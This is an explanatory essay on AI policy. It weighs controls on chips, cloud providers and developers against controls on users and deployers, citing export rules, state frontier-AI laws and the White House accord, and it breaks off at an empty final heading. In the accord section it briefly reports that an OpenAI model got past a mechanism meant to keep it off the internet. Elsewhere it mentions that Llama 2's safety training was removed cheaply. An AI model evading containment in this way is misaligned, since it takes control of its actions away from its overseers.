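# Demand-side and supply-side controls on harmful AI capabilities

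## Supply, demand and the chain from chips to users

Supply-side and demand-side controls are two ways for a government to limit something harmful that people buy or use. A supply-side control acts on those who produce or provide the thing, to make it scarcer, more expensive or less dangerous. A demand-side control reduces how many people or organisations seek, buy or use it, or changes how they use it. The terms are most familiar from drug policy, where governments seize shipments to reduce supply and pay for treatment and school programmes to reduce demand.

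Some artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities do harm in the wrong hands or the wrong setting, such as turning a photograph of a classmate into a fake nude or writing fraudulent messages by the thousand. Governments can put pressure on the firms that make such a capability possible, including chipmakers, cloud companies and the developers who train AI models. They can also put pressure on those who want it, including users, paying customers, and the businesses and agencies that build AI into their work. Which approach does more good depends on the harm, and much of the disagreement is about fairly simple economics.

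### Seven stages

AI reaches its users through a long chain of businesses. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, divides the chain into seven stages. American lawmakers and officials have intervened at all seven.

At the top of the chain are the companies that design and make the specialised chips on which developers train and run models. The main measure at this stage is export control. The United States announced its first limits on foreign sales of advanced AI chips in late 2022 and has revised them several times since. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 also requires a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials feared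 that chips sold in these countries would end up in China.

Cloud providers, the next stage in the chain, own data centres full of chips and rent out time on them. The industry calls both the chips and the time "compute". The November rule also covers this stage. It requires a licence for advanced chips if they serve a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, presents this as a way to stop customers from using over the internet chips they may not import.

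Data suppliers collect, sell or label the data developers use to train their models. Some laws apply at this stage. For example, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a person's consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, which affects anyone who trains facial recognition models.

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind come next in the chain. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own safety framework.

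A deployer puts a model into a product or service. Sometimes the developer does this itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but often another company builds on a model it did not train. Illinois's August 2025 ban on AI therapy chatbots is a blunt example of a rule on deployers.

Intermediaries, such as app stores, payment processors, web hosts and social networks, connect suppliers and users without making the capability. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, once someone notifies them. The Act also covers end users, the last stage of the chain, by making it a crime to publish such images.

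One company can play several of these roles. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of Google, which rents out compute through Google Cloud, holds a vast store of training data in YouTube, develops models at Google DeepMind and deploys them in Gemini. A duty on Google would be hard to make sense of unless it specified a role, such as cloud provider.

### Who counts as supply and who as demand

A measure can act on demand at one point in the chain and on supply at another. For example, a company that builds a counselling app on another company's model buys from the model's developer and sells to patients. When a state bans AI therapy, the developer loses a customer, which reduces demand for its model, and patients lose access to the app, which reduces the supply of counselling products.

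Drug policy sources also disagree about where supply ends and demand begins. Under *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, "demand reduction" covers treatment, education and similar work by federal drug agencies, "other than an enforcement activity". "Supply reduction" includes domestic law enforcement, which can aim to reduce the "availability or use" of illegal drugs. An arrest for possession therefore counts as supply reduction. The National Research Council's *Understanding the Demand for Illegal Drugs* (2010), however, classifies police action against users as something that lowers demand.

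People move between the roles as well. Many heavy drug users also sell a little, as the National Research Council points out, so a treatment programme can take both workers and customers away from dealers. In AI, some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. A user who downloads one, strips out its safeguards and posts the result becomes a supplier.

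The line between supply and demand is a convention. Here, chipmakers, cloud providers, data suppliers and developers count as supply, while users, buyers and deployers count as demand. "Deployer" includes an organisation that uses AI in its own work, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it, which Curl and Rozenshtein would class as an end user. Intermediaries form a separate category because they neither make the capability nor want it for themselves.

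If a control could count as either supply-side or demand-side, its classification depends on who has to act. A know-your-customer check, in which a cloud provider verifies who is renting its chips, is a supply-side control because the seller has to carry it out, even though it singles out certain buyers.

Putting deployers on the demand side separates those who made a capability from those who chose to use it. This also matters for enforcement, because a state often has little hope of enforcing its rules against a developer abroad but can enforce them against the local company that deploys the foreign model (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). According to the same post, longer and more complex value chains are blurring the difference between developer and deployer, so the convention will not fit every firm.

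### Price, availability and penalties

A control can reduce harmful use in three ways. It can make the capability more expensive or harder to obtain, take it off the market entirely, or raise the expected penalty for misuse. Governments also try to change what people want through education or treatment, which make up a large part of demand-side drug policy.

One sum brings price, effort and penalty together:

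Full cost to the user = price + effort + (chance of being caught × cost of the penalty)

Suppose a person wants to make an illegal image with an AI tool. The tool costs $5. Finding it and getting it to work takes time that the person values at $10. The chance of being caught is 1 in 100, and the penalty would cost the person $2,000, so the expected penalty is $20. The full cost is $35. If a control adds a dollar to the price of the tool, the price rises by 20% but the full cost rises by less than 3%. For cheap tools, effort and risk may therefore matter much more than price.

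Removing some sellers of a capability only makes users search longer for it. In the extreme case, where every seller disappears, getting the capability takes so much effort that no ordinary user will bother.

Research on crime suggests that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, even though doubling the fine and doubling the chance of being caught raise the expected penalty equally. Curl and Rozenshtein, who cite a review of this research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, conclude that money spent on detecting AI misuse may do more than longer sentences. The finding also means that deterrence is weak where users are anonymous or live abroad, because they are harder to catch, however severe the legal penalty.

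### Price elasticity of demand

How far a price rise cuts use depends on the price elasticity of demand:

Elasticity = percentage change in the quantity demanded ÷ percentage change in price

The price elasticity of demand is normally negative, because people buy less when the price goes up. Economists call demand elastic when the elasticity's absolute value is greater than 1 and inelastic when it is less than 1. In one hypothetical market for AI tools, hobbyists make cartoon portraits and could easily find another pastime. In another, fraudsters write scam messages, and the tool costs very little compared with what they take from victims. A control raises the price by 20% in both markets.

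| | Cartoon portraits | Scam messages |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | −2 | −0.1 |
| Price per use | $10, then $12 | $10, then $12 |
| Uses per month | 1,000, then 600 | 1,000, then 980 |
| Buyers' total spending | $10,000, then $7,200 | $10,000, then $11,760 |

The same rise removes 40% of the harmless use and 2% of the harmful use. It also increases the revenue of the fraudsters' suppliers. This effect is familiar from drug markets, and the National Research Council treats it as an argument for working on demand. When fewer people want a product, both the quantity sold and the price fall, so sellers earn less.

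In practice, controls usually raise suppliers' costs rather than set a price, and supply and demand then determine the price. In the National Research Council's model, the same increase in enforcement raises the price a lot and reduces use a little when demand is inelastic, but raises the price a little and reduces use a lot when demand is elastic. A sharp rise in street price may therefore mean that a control has done little to reduce consumption.

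Elasticity also has two parts: when the price rises, some people quit and the rest use less. If a 10% increase makes 3% quit and the others use 2% less each, the participation elasticity is −0.3, the conditional elasticity is −0.2, and the total is their sum, −0.5. For some AI harms, participation matters more, because a person who makes a single fake nude of a classmate has already done the damage.

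These figures can vary for the same product. For example, buyers respond more to a lasting price change than to a temporary one. Most published estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs fall between 0 and −1.

Evidence on how price affects AI use is recent and comes mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models and bills by the token, a small chunk of text. *State of AI* (2026) reports that across the models sold there, a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which implies an elasticity of about −0.06. Businesses with important work willingly pay high prices, while hobbyists choose the cheapest models. But the comparison is between different models, and the cheap ones are often worse, so it is weak evidence of how use would change if one model's price rose.

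Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, come closer to answering that question. They tracked daily price differences between companies selling the same model and found an elasticity just above 1 in size, though they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from that of demand on price. Their figure probably overstates how much total use would fall if every seller charged more, because customers who leave one seller can buy the same model from another.

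### Copied models and scarce chips

Unlike most goods, an AI model costs almost nothing to copy, though training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Once an open-weight model is out, deleting one copy leaves all the others working, whereas replacing a seized kilogram of cocaine requires somebody to grow, process and smuggle another. Models also don't wear out. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, note that a system trained in 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did on the day of its release.

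Competition among companies hosting the copies then drives the price down. The number of companies running models for customers on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, and most served open models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability, which only the developer and its chosen partners can run. The lowest price for using a model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years.

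It is hard for a control to keep prices up when they are falling quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of running models, adjusted for quality, falls by about 70% a year. At that rate, if a measure doubled the price of a capability, the price would return to its original level in about seven months.

A closed model differs in that the customer never holds a copy. The customer sends a request, and the developer's or cloud provider's chips produce the answer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes the tokens that make up the answer as "non-storable and non-transferable", meaning that the customer uses them immediately and cannot resell them, unlike an e-book or a software licence. The supplier can refuse a request, close an account or change the price at any time.

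Chips are physical and scarce. Each chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second, and when one customer is using all of that capacity, nobody else can use the chip. A government that controls who gets chips can therefore raise the price of compute or withhold it, which it cannot do with a file already on the internet.

A copied open model still has to run on a chip, so a chip shortage limits its use to some extent. How much depends on how much computing the harm requires. Training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place, but making one fake image takes very little computing. A shortage severe enough to prevent that would first stop nearly all other computing.

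### Replacement and substitution

A control can succeed against its immediate target without reducing the harm. New suppliers may take over the business of those who were shut down, which is called replacement, or users may switch to a different product when the one they wanted becomes harder to get, which is called substitution.

Open-weight models show how one supplier can replace another. Demirer and colleagues found that some models were sold by more than 20 companies at once. If a regulator closed one of these hosts, its customers could get the same model from another that day. Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that where entry is easy, a rule that binds only established firms may just move the activity to less scrupulous ones.

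When a rival releases a better model, buyers on OpenRouter can switch to it by editing a single line of text. Zhang and colleagues tracked 62 leading model versions and found that the typical one lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. About four fifths of the lost share went to newer versions from other developers. Regulation did not cause these switches, but they show how easily customers can leave a model that starts refusing their requests, provided that a rival will accept them.

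But OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch. Large companies that have tested a model and built it into their systems move more slowly. The speed of switching also depends on the kind of work. In programming, a leading version lost half its share in nine weeks, while in role-play this took seven months and in translation there was no decline.

A government can address replacement by restricting an input that every supplier needs, such as chips, or by regulating users. To address substitution, it has to regulate the use itself, so that switching products doesn't get around the rule. The Illinois ban does this for deployers, since a therapy company cannot escape it by swapping one developer's model for another's. It does less about patients, who can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot.

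## The case for restricting developers and compute

Every company that trains a leading AI model needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can make them. People who favour supply-side controls see this as the best opening governments have. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give a detailed version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

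1. A few firms control the inputs to the most capable models.
2. Governments can watch those inputs and withhold them.
3. Users are too many and too well hidden for governments to police.
4. Some harms are so large that punishing the culprit afterwards is no use.

If all this is true, a government that wants to prevent the worst harms has to act before a dangerous model exists, by restricting the companies that train models and the chips they use. Sastry and colleagues still expect any regime for frontier models, the most capable of their time, to include rules on deployment, but they think those rules are not enough on their own.

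Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI that far surpasses people to cause human extinction by default, because they believe nobody knows how to control it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they argue that governments should build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop frontier AI development on demand, and eventually use it. The halt might last decades. Controls on specialised chips are one of the main ways they propose to enforce it.

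### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to a model because it can be detected, withheld from users and measured, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Large clusters of chips are detectable because they use so much power. In 2023, Amazon's cloud business announced a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A machine holding eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage and networking. The owner of such a site needs permits and a large electricity supply, and the building is usually easy to find on satellite images, though a determined owner could hide it underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a model or doing something else, so a regulator would need the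 owner to report that.

Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can keep anyone else from using them, which nobody can do with a published idea. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Officials can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up what each one can do. An H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves about 30% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) takes about 94 million chip-hours. A company with 20,000 H100s could finish it in a little over six months, while a company with 1,000 would need more than ten years. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can therefore estimate what it is able to train, but can't make a similar calculation from the talent of its researchers.

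The AI chip supply chain is concentrated at several points. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips. To print the finest circuits, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Many supply-side controls are undermined when new suppliers replace the restricted ones, but replacement is unusually slow here because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

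Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

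These are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. The last column matters most for policy because it suggests that a government loses much of its control once training ends.

### From counting chips to stopping a training run

The simplest measures would only give governments information. Cloud providers could verify their largest customers and report very large training runs. Chipmakers and resellers could record each chip sale in an international registry, so an auditor could trace a missing batch. If a model caused harm, officials could ask the cloud provider to shut it down and identify the customer.

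The United States briefly had part of this system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters and training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remains in state law.

Other proposals would change the chips themselves. A manufacturer could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside a small authorised group, which would make it hard to link thousands of them for training without affecting smaller jobs. It could also build in a digital licence, so that the chip slows down or stops unless a regulator renews it. Under the most drastic proposal, a large training run would start only if several parties had each signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call these ideas highly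 speculative and disagree about which, if any, governments should adopt.

### Hidden users and irreversible harm

One copy of a frontier model may need only a few dozen chips to run, and sometimes far fewer. Thieves can steal a model, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. A government that relied on policing users would have to find every copy, including those held by criminals and hostile states, who have little to fear from its courts. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations developing AI at the frontier.

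The premise that users are hidden is persuasive for criminals and spies but much less so for ordinary customers. A hospital that buys an AI system has an address and a licence it could lose, and someone who uses a closed model usually has an account with the supplier.

One argument for restricting developers and compute is that some harms are irreversible. If someone uses a model to design a new pathogen and posts the design online, restricting the model afterwards cannot undo the release. Governments already control the ingredients of some weapons for this reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers precursor chemicals as well as finished weapons, and states restrict the sale of nuclear materials.

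Lawsuits also give developers too little reason to be careful when the potential damage exceeds what they could pay. If a model causes $100 billion of damage and its developer is worth $10 billion, the developer can pay for only a tenth of the harm, even if the victims are certain to win in court. Barnett and Scher worry about the extreme case, in which no courts remain to hear the claim.

However, nobody has observed harms on this scale from AI, so the case for acting early depends on forecasts. If the forecasts are wrong, the controls burden society for little benefit. Sastry and colleagues accept part of this point and recommend chip controls only for risks serious enough to justify preventive action.

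### State laws and the White House accord

American lawmakers have acted on only part of this argument. The main rules on developers require documents, reports and audits. California and New York use compute to decide which developers to regulate, but neither state restricts who may have chips or requires a licence to train a model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be, since each company writes its own framework.

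New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act also covers companies based elsewhere if their models operate in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

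The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Tools that make fake nude images of pupils and biased hiring systems would not meet this definition, however many people they affected. The Act also excludes smaller models, even dangerous ones.

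New York is still building the means to enforce the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The governor has also suggested that the state could require an AI "kill switch", which would be far stronger than anything in the Act.

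Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits address a weakness of the other two laws, which rely heavily on companies' own reports. The audit requirement doesn't apply to smaller developers or to businesses that deploy other companies' models.

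The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). A company is covered only if it has signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on frontier models:

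- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies and had not always worked. In one case, an OpenAI model got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

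The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board review by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

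The accord covers the leading chip designer and several developers, but Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three biggest cloud providers, have not signed it. Together with Google, they own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models.

### Falling compute requirements

The most serious technical objection is that controllable inputs such as compute matter less every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly this happened. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

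Falling compute requirements are a problem for any fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. If the requirement halves every eight months, after about 27 months a developer could reproduce that ability with 10^25 operations, well below the level at which the California and New York laws apply. With halving times of 5 or 14 months, the two ends of the range, this would take about 17 or 47 months. Cheaper chips also help later developers, because each dollar buys more operations.

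The data end in 2023, so the present rate may be different. Zhang and colleagues more recently estimated that the quality-adjusted price of running a model falls by about 70% a year, which suggests a similar pace. But that price also reflects cheaper hardware and competition, and it applies to running models rather than training them.

Sastry and colleagues reply that efficiency gains also help the leading developers. A company with a huge cluster can use the same discoveries to build an even better model, so the most capable models will keep coming from a few large developers as long as extra compute keeps improving results. New dangers would then appear first at large developers, where regulators can act, and society would have some time to prepare before the dangerous capabilities spread.

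How well restricting compute works depends on the harm. It works where the danger comes from having a better model than everyone else, as it might in a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks. It works much less well where a fixed level of ability is enough to cause harm. For example, a model that can help design a pathogen is still dangerous after better models come out. Restricting compute delays harms of this kind, which is useful only if governments use the time to build defences such as vaccines or better screening.

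### Harmful uses that need little compute

Some dangerous models don't need much compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Biden's executive order addressed this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models. The California and New York laws have a single threshold of 10^26, so a specialised biology model could fall well below it.

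People also need little money or hardware to alter or run a finished model. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one chip, and the altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. By then the image generator Stable Diffusion could run, slowly, on a phone. Sastry and colleagues concede that chip controls cannot reliably reach uses like these and that governments will need other policies. They also expect people to evade the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or using weaker ones.

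These concessions limit the argument to harms that require a frontier model. Fake sexual images, automated scams and most misuse of older models fall outside it.

### The burden on harmless users

Nearly all computing is harmless, and heavy restrictions on it would make chips scarcer and raise prices for everyone who uses AI. Higher prices would probably cause hobbyists to give up before fraudsters do.

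Supporters answer that the controls can be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million at the cloud prices of the time. No consumer, university laboratory or start-up operated on that scale, so identity checks at that level would have affected only large companies.

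But a compute threshold meant for a few large companies may not stay that narrow. As AI companies grow, more of them will train models above 10^26 operations for ordinary commercial reasons, and the rule will end up covering much of the industry. Regulators could raise the threshold over time to prevent this, but falling compute requirements are a reason to lower it, because they put dangerous abilities within reach of smaller projects. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically review the controlled technologies, but a review cannot remove this conflict. Unless a regulator can test for dangerous abilities directly, it will have to inspect more and more harmless work to keep catching models that have them.

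### Power for incumbents and governments

Chips are easy to control because the industry is concentrated, but that concentration also makes the control dangerous. If companies need official approval to obtain or use a large cluster, firms that already have a cluster gain an advantage over newcomers, and they have the money to lobby over the rules. Under the White House accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, which puts six incumbents in a good position to shape any later law. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the risk that corporations will capture the regulator. Five of the paper's nineteen authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation.

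The state laws reduce the burden on small developers by exempting those with less than $500 million in revenue from the heaviest duties. A start-up that trains a frontier model in New York still has to report incidents, but it doesn't have to register or publish a safety framework. The exemption would not help small firms get chips if a future government rationed them.

Governments could abuse the same powers. A state that can switch off chips remotely could disable those of political opponents or foreign companies, and so could an attacker who broke into the system. Secrecy makes such abuse harder to notice. New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Trump administration has asked companies to share powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The *Coalition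 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of AI policy advocates in September, objected to the confidential review process and urged the president to publish the framework behind it.

Sastry and colleagues propose legal safeguards, privacy protections and a focus on industrial-scale computing. Sharing control among several parties would also make it harder for one official to act alone, although each party might then block useful work. Barnett and Scher argue instead that the alternatives are worse. They rate the risk of authoritarian lock-in as medium under an internationally agreed halt but high if the United States races to build the most powerful AI under government control. They also rate it as medium if governments continue with light regulation, so they claim no advantage on this risk for a halt over the present course. They prefer a halt because of their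 much higher estimates of the danger from misuse and from losing control of AI.

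## The case for targeting users, buyers and deployers

Scam messages, fake images and carelessly used hiring systems need little computing power, so controls on chips and large developers mostly fail to prevent them. But each involves someone's decision about how to use AI. Supporters of demand-side controls want governments to focus on that decision and leave the technology largely alone, even when the model is powerful.

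The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give one of the strongest versions of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to cause trouble much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they think the main defences against misuse belong close to where the harm would happen.

### Harm depends on context

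Their main example is a phishing attack on a company. The attacker scans social media for personal details, picks employees who have revealed a lot about themselves, writes each a convincing email and uses the passwords they give away. When somebody asks a model for a persuasive email, the model cannot distinguish one that will sell shoes from one that will steal a password. Only the attacker's own software puts the steps together. A developer who tries to prevent phishing will therefore either turn away honest marketers or let most criminals through.

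The example is a little too convenient, since using stolen passwords is malicious in almost any setting. But the argument holds for the writing, which AI makes much easier.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen email filters, browser protections and staff training, which help whether a person or an AI wrote a fraudulent message. Some of these are not demand-side controls in the strict sense. An email filter, for example, puts no duty on the fraudster, but it makes each message less likely to earn him anything, so a tool that writes such messages is less useful to him.

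Restricting a capability can also take it away from defenders. Software companies use AI to find flaws in their own code before attackers do. If developers trained their models to refuse this work, the companies would lose a useful tool, while determined attackers could train models of their own.

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute applies similar reasoning to organisations. It argues that harm comes from how a model, the people around it and their institution work together, so testing the model alone will miss much of it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The hospital knows how many nurses are on the night shift and whether they feel able to overrule the system, but the developer doesn't. The essay proposes that deployers start with the harms their own use could cause and work backwards to the causes, without having to answer for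 every risk the model might pose elsewhere.

### Toolmakers and wrongdoers

Another argument, made by Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, is that limits on releasing models unfairly burden the companies that make a useful tool, and the public that would benefit from it, because of what a few criminals might do. They cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime with their instructions.

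Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, compares AI developers with carmakers, who do not have to pay damages when a suicide bomber drives one of their cars into a market. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, points out that everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes people only for crimes they commit. He adds that pre-release tests cannot cover tools that do not yet exist. Stoica is a professor at Berkeley and a co-founder of Databricks and other AI businesses, so he has a financial interest in the rules.

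Neither comparison is perfect. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that carmakers must design for "ordinary abuse" of their cars, even abuse that the law or a contract forbids. Stoica himself mentions that drivers and doctors need qualifications before they start. A dangerous AI system, unlike a dangerous person, can also be copied a million times overnight.

American politicians disagree along much the same lines. A White House framework of March 2026 proposed that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's unlawful conduct, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that existing legal doctrines may already make developers liable for some of that conduct. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models,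 according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* reviewed state AI bills and found that most do not regulate how developers build their systems.

### Local deployers and foreign developers

Few countries have a leading AI developer, but nearly all have businesses that use AI. *Global AI Governance—Part 2* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, 2024) calls such a country a "deployer state" and argues that it has more power than it seems to. Courts can summon a local business's managers and seize its assets. Deployers are also likely to be numerous and fairly small, so they are less able than the largest technology firms to outbid a regulator for experts. A business that follows the rules has a reason to take action against a competitor that saves money by breaking them.

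The Dutch case against Clearview AI shows why this matters. Clearview, an American company, sells facial recognition based on photographs it gathers from the internet without permission. Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million more if it did not stop. Clearview had not paid earlier fines in France and Greece, according to Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024). Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

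The authority therefore turned to possible customers. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect "hefty fines", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. A Dutch organisation cannot ignore such a fine the way an American company can. But the threat only protects people from Dutch users. It does not remove Dutch faces from Clearview's database of some 30 billion photographs, and customers in other countries can still search it.

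The jurisdiction argument also depends on where the harmful user is. A fraudster abroad is at least as hard to reach as a developer abroad. For officials in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, the developer may be the easiest party to reach. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers cannot fix every risk. They suggest that smaller states cooperate through international standards bodies, which usually give each country one vote.

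### Ways to act on users and buyers

Governments have a wide choice of instruments:

| Instrument | Who carries it out | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Offences for use or possession | Police and courts | Raise the expected penalty |
| Know-your-customer checks | Developers and cloud providers | Keep out known offenders and make others traceable |
| Account bans | Developers and platforms | Cut off a user who has broken the rules |
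| Duties on deployers | Businesses and agencies that use AI | Make them check and supervise their own use |
| Purchasing rules | Public bodies and other large buyers | Deny sales to products without safeguards |
| Age limits | Usually sellers and platforms | Keep children away from unsuitable products |
| Warnings | Search engines, platforms and AI services | Make a person reconsider before acting |
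| Treatment | Health services and charities | Reduce the wish to offend |

Know-your-customer checks, account bans and most age limits are supply-side controls, but they matter to this argument because they target particular users and leave the capability available to everyone else.

An offence can cover attempts, so the police need not wait for a victim. It can also cover possession, which helps when they find illegal material but cannot prove who made it. Offences work better alongside checks that connect an account to a real person, because deterrence depends on the chance of being caught. A developer could compare new customers with lists of known scammers or with the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. An account ban is more an obstacle than a punishment, since the user has to open another account or find another supplier.

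The European Union's AI Act imposes detailed duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment or medical diagnosis. They must follow the provider's instructions, train and support the staff who oversee the system, use suitable input data, watch for problems and keep logs, according to Mondaq's *Regulation of AI Operators in the Global Supply Chain*. Some must also assess the effects on people's rights. Purchasing rules can also influence developers. If a health service buys only systems that pass a certain test, developers who want to sell to it have a reason to pass the test even where no law requires them to, though a small buyer may receive no bids.

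Warnings and treatment don't depend on catching anyone. A search engine can show a warning to an anonymous user, and someone worried about his own behaviour can contact a confidential helpline. Neither is likely to do much to stop a fraudster motivated by money.

### From capability to response

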